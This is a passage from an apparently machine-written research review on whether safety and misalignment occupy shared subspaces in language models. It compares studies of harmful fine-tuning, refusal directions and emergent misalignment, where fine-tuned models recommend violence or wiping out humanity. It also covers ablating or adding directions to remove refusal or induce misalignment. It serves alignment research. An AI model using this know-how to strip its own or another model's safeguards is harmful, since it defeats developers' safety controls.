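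Zhou and colleagues say that the subspace stays stable during fine-tuning, but they computed it only in the aligned model. The successful repairs show that fine-tuned models still respond to the original directions, but not that recomputing the directions after fine-tuning would give the same ones.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) makes a related claim about gradients. It finds that the gradient from a single refusal example has low rank, and that different refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions, so training on one example can restore safety. The low rank is partly built in. The gradient for a weight matrix is

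$$G=\sum_t g_t x_t^\top ,$$

with one term for each token, where $x_t$ is the layer's input and $g_t$ the gradient at its output. Its rank can't exceed the number of tokens, which is small for one short example. The agreement between refusals is more informative, but Labunets' analysis suggests an ordinary reason for it, which is that refusals tend to open with the same words.

### Useful and harmful learning in the same directions

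Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the candidate subspace is specific to safety. They fine-tuned each of five aligned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. From each fine-tuning update, they kept only the part in the top *k* output directions of the alignment update and added it back to the aligned model. If those directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve the effect of the harmful training much better than keeping random directions would, but preserve the effect of the mathematics training no better.

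One control used the same number of singular vectors picked at random from the alignment update, and the other used singular vectors of a random matrix. The table shows the fraction of the fine-tuning effect that remained when half of the directions were kept. Each value is the remaining change in score divided by the change from the full update, calculated from the published scores. The "random" columns average the two controls.

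| Model | Mathematics, leading directions | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, leading directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

The leading directions did better than random ones for both kinds of training in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour. They found no sign that harmful updates fell into the leading directions more than useful ones did. The share of each update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to *k*.

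The symmetry is less exact than they suggest. On average, the leading directions beat random ones by 23 percentage points for harmfulness and 13 for mathematics. In Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness score was 2.61 with the leading directions and 2.09 or 2.15 with random ones, while mathematics accuracy was 26% and 25%, respectively. The mathematics results are imprecise because accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points and fine-tuning raised them by only 7 to 23 points. The results are evidence against a subspace used only for safety, but there could still be one that matters more for safety than for mathematics.

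The next experiment mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% harmful examples, and removed the leading directions from the update instead of keeping them. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than when random directions were removed, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. This result runs counter to the extra harmfulness in the table above, and it suggests that such a filter would reduce usefulness at least as much as it improved safety. The experiment's published table is labelled as keeping the directions, and its scores rise with *k*, so only the trend described in the text is usable.

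Ponkshe and colleagues got much the same results when they projected one layer at a time, and when they made Llama 3.2 1B safer with DPO. They also repeated the tests on base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. Those tests are weaker evidence about safety, because the training barely worked. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74.

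### Comparing the updates directly

Safety might still lie in some other set of directions. To look for such a set, Ponkshe and colleagues took enough leading directions of each update to account for a given share of its squared length, then measured how much these subspaces overlapped between updates. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but in every layer of all five models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates did. If safety had its own subspace, we would expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most, because harmful fine-tuning undoes what alignment did.

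Part of this may come from the training procedure. The researchers made the useful and harmful updates themselves, from the same starting weights and with the same settings, while the models' developers made the alignment updates. This difference can't explain the results for the models tuned on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped most with the useful update, even though the safety and harmful data came from the same collection. The overlap expected by chance may also differ between pairs, because the updates need different numbers of directions to reach the threshold.

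A comparison that keeps only the largest directions could also miss a small safety component. Suppose each of two updates needs 100 directions to reach the threshold in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and they share exactly one direction, which controls refusal. The shared direction adds 0.01 to the overlap, while chance alone gives 100/4,096, or 0.024. If the direction is too weak to be among the 100, it adds nothing. Lowering the threshold for including directions would include it, but also thousands of others. Missing this direction could matter, because Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a model's activations can be enough to stop refusal.

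The same problem affects the test on activations. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of variation for mathematics problems and for two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each set. The directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. But a refusal direction may account for too little of the total variation to be among the main directions, so the comparison could miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions control refusal in a given model, but dispute the stronger claim that safety has one stable subspace that developers can edit without affecting anything else.

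### Important and exclusive subspaces

These findings are mostly compatible, because a subspace in the same model can be *important* for safety without being *exclusive* to it. It is important if changing the weights within it changes refusal, and exclusive if such changes leave other abilities alone. *LoX* provides evidence that a few directions are important, while Ponkshe and colleagues provide evidence that the leading directions aren't exclusive.

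They do conflict over how fine-tuning causes damage. If the damage comes from counteracting the leading alignment directions, a harmful update restricted to those directions should still do considerable harm. In Llama 2 7B, restricting the update to the top 1% of directions, about 40 per matrix, raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full update raised it to 3.41. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to act mostly through other directions. But the two alignment updates differed. Perin and colleagues trained only on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, while Meta's training also taught Llama 2 to hold a conversation, which may account for many of the leading directions.

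The tests also consider only the output side of each matrix. Suppose harmful prompts reach a layer as the vector $v_h$ and mathematics problems as an orthogonal vector $v_m$, and the two fine-tuning updates are $u v_h^\top$ and $u v_m^\top$. Both updates change the layer's output along *u*, so a projection onto *u* keeps both and their overlap is 1. But the first affects only harmful prompts and the second only mathematics problems, so a projection on the input side would separate them perfectly.

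*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts each fine-tuning update to satisfy $\Delta W X = 0$, where the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs on harmful prompts, so that the layer's response to those inputs can't change. This protects refusal without needing a subspace used only for safety. But it may block useful learning, because harmful prompts share grammar, vocabulary and topics with ordinary ones.

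A similar distinction applies to individual weights and neurons. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements for a "safety region". Changing it should change safety, changing it should leave other abilities intact, and different safety datasets should identify the same region. They tested the third requirement by running four published methods on ten datasets each. They then divided the number of components selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one. Most of these ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72. One method gave 0.01 in Mistral 7B, and the researchers couldn't get another, which looks for whole layers, to work.

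Requiring all ten datasets to agree is strict, since one unusual dataset lowers the figure. Li and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing the components that the same methods selected for ordinary instructions. For neurons in Llama 2 7B, agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten datasets select 100 neurons between them, 62 of which are on every list. For agreement to fall to 0.16, at least 55 of those 62 must also be important for ordinary instructions. Most of the neurons that repeat across safety datasets are therefore ones the model also needs for other tasks.

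### LoRA updates that avoid the model's main directions

How separate safety appears also depends on the training method. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models to refuse 4,000 adversarial requests, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They compared the top eight input directions of each safety update with the top eight of the weight matrix it changed, and recorded the largest of the 64 pairwise cosines. This value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

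In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA cut the rate of harmful answers on one adversarial benchmark from 18.3% to 0.45%, and full fine-tuning cut it to 0.05%. But full fine-tuning on refusals alone lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 54% to 9%, while LoRA left it at 53%. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace where it doesn't interfere with the model's existing abilities.

LoRA's random starting matrix *A* probably explains much of the low similarity, since it largely determines the update's input directions. If those directions were random, their largest cosine with the top eight directions of the weights would be about 0.06 at width 4,096, across all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In full fine-tuning, the input directions come from the activations instead, and the pretrained weights probably respond strongly to the directions that dominate those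 activations.

The training data also seem to have some effect. LoRA updates for finance and code were more similar to the model's weights than the safety update was, although they also started from random values. The difference might come from the subject of the data, or from how far training moved *A* from its starting point.

A pretrained matrix usually responds to thousands of input directions, so an update can be orthogonal to the top eight and still affect ordinary prompts. The effect depends on how far those prompts' activations extend along the update's input directions. Mou and colleagues measured smaller activation changes on harmless prompts with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, which is more direct evidence of low interference than the cosine similarities are.

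The two methods produced similar refusal rates, but their updates relate very differently to the same starting weights. LoRA's input directions also depend on the random seed. A "safety subspace" computed from one LoRA run therefore may not describe where another LoRA run, or full fine-tuning, would put the same behaviour.

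## Fine-tunes that make a model misaligned: one direction or several?

If alignment occupied a single direction in a model, any dataset that undoes it should move the model back along that direction. Researchers can test this using *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence for quick money or called for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

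Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. These datasets can all misalign the same starting model, so we can compare the resulting directions without a rotation.

Most studies have another model score the answers, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, so rates from studies with different questions are not comparable.

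### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

The main evidence for a single direction comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different narrow datasets. For each fine-tuned model, the misalignment direction at each layer was the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

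Directions taken from one model also reduced misalignment when ablated in others. One model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Ablating its layer-24 direction lowered this to 0.25% when done at every layer and to 4% when done only at layer 24. In models trained on other data, ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that finding one effective direction doesn't rule out a representation with more dimensions, and it didn't rule one out for refusal either.

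### Code-style data gives different directions

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this convergence is general. (They are a different group from the one that tested safety regions.) In the original model's activations, the three advice datasets lie close together, and code lies much farther away. So the cosines might be high because the datasets are similar.

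They tested this by changing the format of a dataset while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as advice on how to write a program. They also reformatted a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes misalignment. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The table gives the cosines between misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets.

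| Starting model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
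| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The cosine of 0.46 is the most informative because the two datasets contain the same bad advice in different formats. Their directions are less similar than those from two conversational datasets on unrelated subjects. Part of this drop may come from how the directions were estimated. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions in code, so a contrast between their misaligned and aligned answers could also reflect the difference between prose and code.

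The directions' effects differed even more clearly under ablation. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This can happen because ablation sets a projection to zero whether it pointed toward misalignment or away from it. If the medical model's activations usually lie on the aligned side of the code direction, removing that component pushes them toward the misaligned side. Disturbing layer 32 along many other directions might have the same effect, and only a comparison with random directions could rule this out. In either case, the result shows that a direction describing misalignment in one fine-tuned model can be the wrong one to remove from another.

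### Partial overlap after correcting for uneven variance

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less agreement even among the advice datasets. They studied Qwen2.5 32B and corrected for the uneven variance of activations. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, the *whitened* cosine is

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}} .$$

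This is the ordinary cosine after rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose two directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the activations have standard deviations of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Their ordinary cosine is 0.98. After rescaling, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

| Datasets compared | Whitened cosine |
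|---|---|
| Insecure code, different seeds | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

The ordinary cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57, so most of their agreement lay along axes on which activations vary a lot anyway. The values across datasets were far below those across seeds. Estimation noise can't explain the gap, because directions computed from two halves of the answers were nearly the same. But all six cross-dataset values were higher than those for a control direction unrelated to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions share a component but don't form a single axis.

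These results don't simply confirm the format explanation. The pair with the highest whitened cosine combines code with advice, while a pair of advice datasets is near the bottom. Li and colleagues used different models and measures, so we can't tell whether the ordinary cosines would have followed their pattern.

The ordinary cosine may be the better measure for predicting whether one direction can replace another in an intervention, because Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked best along directions near the plain mean difference. For code and medical advice, the intervention results are consistent with the low similarity values. In a model trained on medical advice, ablating its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but ablating the code direction did not reduce it.

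The training method matters too. After training on insecure code, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time with LoRA but only 0.34% with full fine-tuning, averaged over four seeds. In a further seed with both cosines reported, LoRA shifted the activations toward the misalignment direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning shifted them away from it (cosine −0.10). On text unrelated to the misaligned answers, both methods shifted the activations away from that direction, but full fine-tuning did so more. Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment with either method, at rates of 25% and 22%.

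Even with the same method and data, training did not always make the model misaligned. In one of five seeds, the instruction-tuned model trained on insecure code with LoRA was no more misaligned than the one trained on secure code.

Different directions can also have the same effect. Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction, a *persona vector*, without using any data that causes emergent misalignment. Its whitened cosine with the insecure-code direction was only 0.07 to 0.17, yet both directions caused misalignment when added to the base model. But in the instruction-tuned model, adding the persona vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned, while adding the insecure-code direction at its corresponding strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. As with refusal, whether a direction works depends on the model it is added to.

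### A persona subspace that precedes the fine-tuning

The directions discussed so far all come from models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf instead looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning that causes misalignment. He ran the model twice on the same response, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations on the response therefore had to come from the description.

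For each of four subjects, he kept the four main directions of these differences. The four resulting subspaces overlapped far more than chance (0.513), but those for writing style overlapped even more. The persona subspace is not just style, though, since the part common to all four subjects had an overlap of 0.182 with the corresponding part for style and 0.097 with that for topic.

Nadaf then removed or added the subspace and measured the share of misaligned answers.

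| Intervention | None | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to the original model, highest usable strength | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

This is better causal evidence than a direction taken from a misaligned model provides, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before the fine-tuning. But removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned reduced the misalignment by only 36%, so the subspace does not account for all of it.

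The first intervention may also remove more than misalignment. With the subspace removed, the fine-tuned model no longer gave bad advice even in the subject it was trained on, so Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention prevents misalignment or stops the model from representing a bad character at all. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have held a much smaller share of the activations, so a fairer control would remove a subspace that holds an equal share.

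Nadaf also measured how far training had shifted activations in a common direction across three existing fine-tunes of the same model. The sharing score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size. This confirms, against a sensible baseline, the convergence that Soligo and colleagues found. But all three datasets consisted of advice (medical, financial and sports), so the result doesn't resolve Li and colleagues' objection. Models trained on good advice would be a better baseline than random adapters, because they would show how much of the shared shift comes from learning to give advice of any kind.

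Nadaf's persona subspace included code as one of its four subjects, and 89% of the code subspace lay within the shared part. But if the prompts for all four subjects described the speaker in similar ways, some of that overlap comes from the prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code may therefore shift the model less within this subspace than the overlap suggests.

All these experiments use one model of one size and start from an instruction-tuned version, so, as with refusal in some model families, it is unclear whether the structure predates alignment. Drake and Eberstadt offer some evidence that it does in the 32-billion-parameter model. A classifier could already distinguish misaligned from aligned answers in the base model's activations, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

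### The direction read from activations and the one an adapter writes

A fine-tune can cause misalignment without writing along the misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter, which can write only along a single vector. That vector had a cosine of 0.04 with the mean-difference misalignment direction, so the two are nearly orthogonal, although 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations from the average of zero for random vectors at this model's width of 5,120.

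One reason may be that a mean difference in activations reflects the words the model has already written as well as the adapter's output. Misaligned and aligned answers contain different words, so the adapter's contribution could be a small part of the difference.

Later layers can also turn one direction into another. Soligo and colleagues ablated the mean-difference direction from the adapter's output, and misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. But by layer 40, the changes produced by the two directions had a cosine of 0.42. They concluded that the misalignment the adapter causes depends on the mean-difference direction in later layers, even though the adapter itself writes very little along that direction.

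One of Nadaf's experiments fits this explanation. He stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning along the persona subspace, and the model still became misaligned 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Blocking the subspace in the activations had prevented misalignment altogether. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable because they trained different sets of matrices, but each had its own control.

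Editing the weights afterwards did not work either. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the writing matrices and estimated it again from the edited model's activations, about 97% of the new estimate lay within the original subspace. Other parts of the network evidently reproduced it. Comparing weight updates could therefore fail to reveal an agreement that is obvious in the activations.

### Shared attention heads and parameters

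Similar directions could still come from different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, which move information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how much this moved the activations at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction.

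Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads tested, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be on all three lists. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, but even if we choose only from those layers, the expected number is about 0.014.

Haseeb and Tahir also restored the original model's outputs at each fine-tuned model's top five heads. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

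| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected heads, so the effect is specific to the selected heads. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Putting their outputs from one model into another recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

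The similarity of the heads may be partly due to the experiment's design. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Three slightly modified copies of one model would probably process the same texts in similar ways, whatever their training. All the runs also used the same random seed. If that seed set LoRA's starting matrix *A*, the adapters began with the same input directions, which could make them rely on the same heads. The behaviour tests used only nine prompts, and all the data again consisted of advice.

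*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. The overlap is weak evidence for a common cause of misalignment unless it is larger than the overlap between updates from unrelated training, such as Altaf's training on instructions and on Wikipedia text.

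Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a more direct test. They estimated how much each weight *w* helps to produce a misaligned model's answers from

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where *L* is the loss on those answers. A negative value means that setting the weight to zero should make the answers less likely. They set the weights with the most negative values to zero in the original model, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks, and then fine-tuned it on the narrow data.

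The model still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases, weights chosen with one dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Different fine-tunes therefore share some parameters that affect behaviour. Subspace overlap alone can't show that effect.

### Misalignment, similar data or a common starting model

The starting model contributes to the convergence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned a model's answers to each question later were. Nadaf's subspace also exists before the training that uses it. But the starting model doesn't fully explain the convergence, because Li and colleagues found cosines from 0.80 to −0.12 between fine-tunes of the same Qwen model.

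The training data also matter. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the farther a prompt was from this average, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifts the activations for training and evaluation prompts in similar directions, especially if the prompts were already similar.

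The kind of task may matter more than its subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfers well between subjects when the task stays the same, such as tutoring, but much less between tasks such as tutoring and critique. Medical, financial and sports advice are the same task on different subjects, so we would expect fine-tuning on them to produce more similar directions than fine-tuning on a broader range of data.

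Li and colleagues take the correlation with distance as evidence that the model does not adopt a generally evil persona. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code, but only −0.08 when they instructed the original models to be evil. In Olmo, however, the two correlations were nearly the same, −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the instruction, so for that model the comparison provides no evidence against a persona.

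Some of the shared change may also come from losing alignment in general. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found that in deeper layers, the activations of a model trained on insecure code moved back toward the base model's. But Drake and Eberstadt found the same movement after training on secure code, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80 for both kinds of data. So movement toward the base model is not enough to cause misalignment, although it could make separate fine-tunes look similar.

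The comparison with secure code also gives the best evidence that part of the direction is specific to misalignment. Fine-tuning with LoRA on insecure code moved the activations toward the misalignment direction, while fine-tuning on secure code hardly moved them along it. Both datasets had the same format and coding requests, so those can't explain the difference. The overlap between the code and medical directions suggests that some of this component is common to different datasets, but the overlap is modest, with a whitened cosine of 0.27.

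Behavioural evidence also suggests that fine-tunes differ. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had increased. A single direction would not easily explain this unless other changes determine what form the misalignment takes. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

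Most of the agreement above 0.8 thus seems to come from training the same starting model on similar data, and a smaller part from misalignment itself. Qwen and Olmo show the same contrast between advice and code, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one model, but doesn't show that their misalignment directions correspond. Syed tried to transfer such directions between small models of different families and found no effect clearly larger than that of random directions, so the evidence for a shared misalignment direction is still limited to models derived from the same pretrained model.
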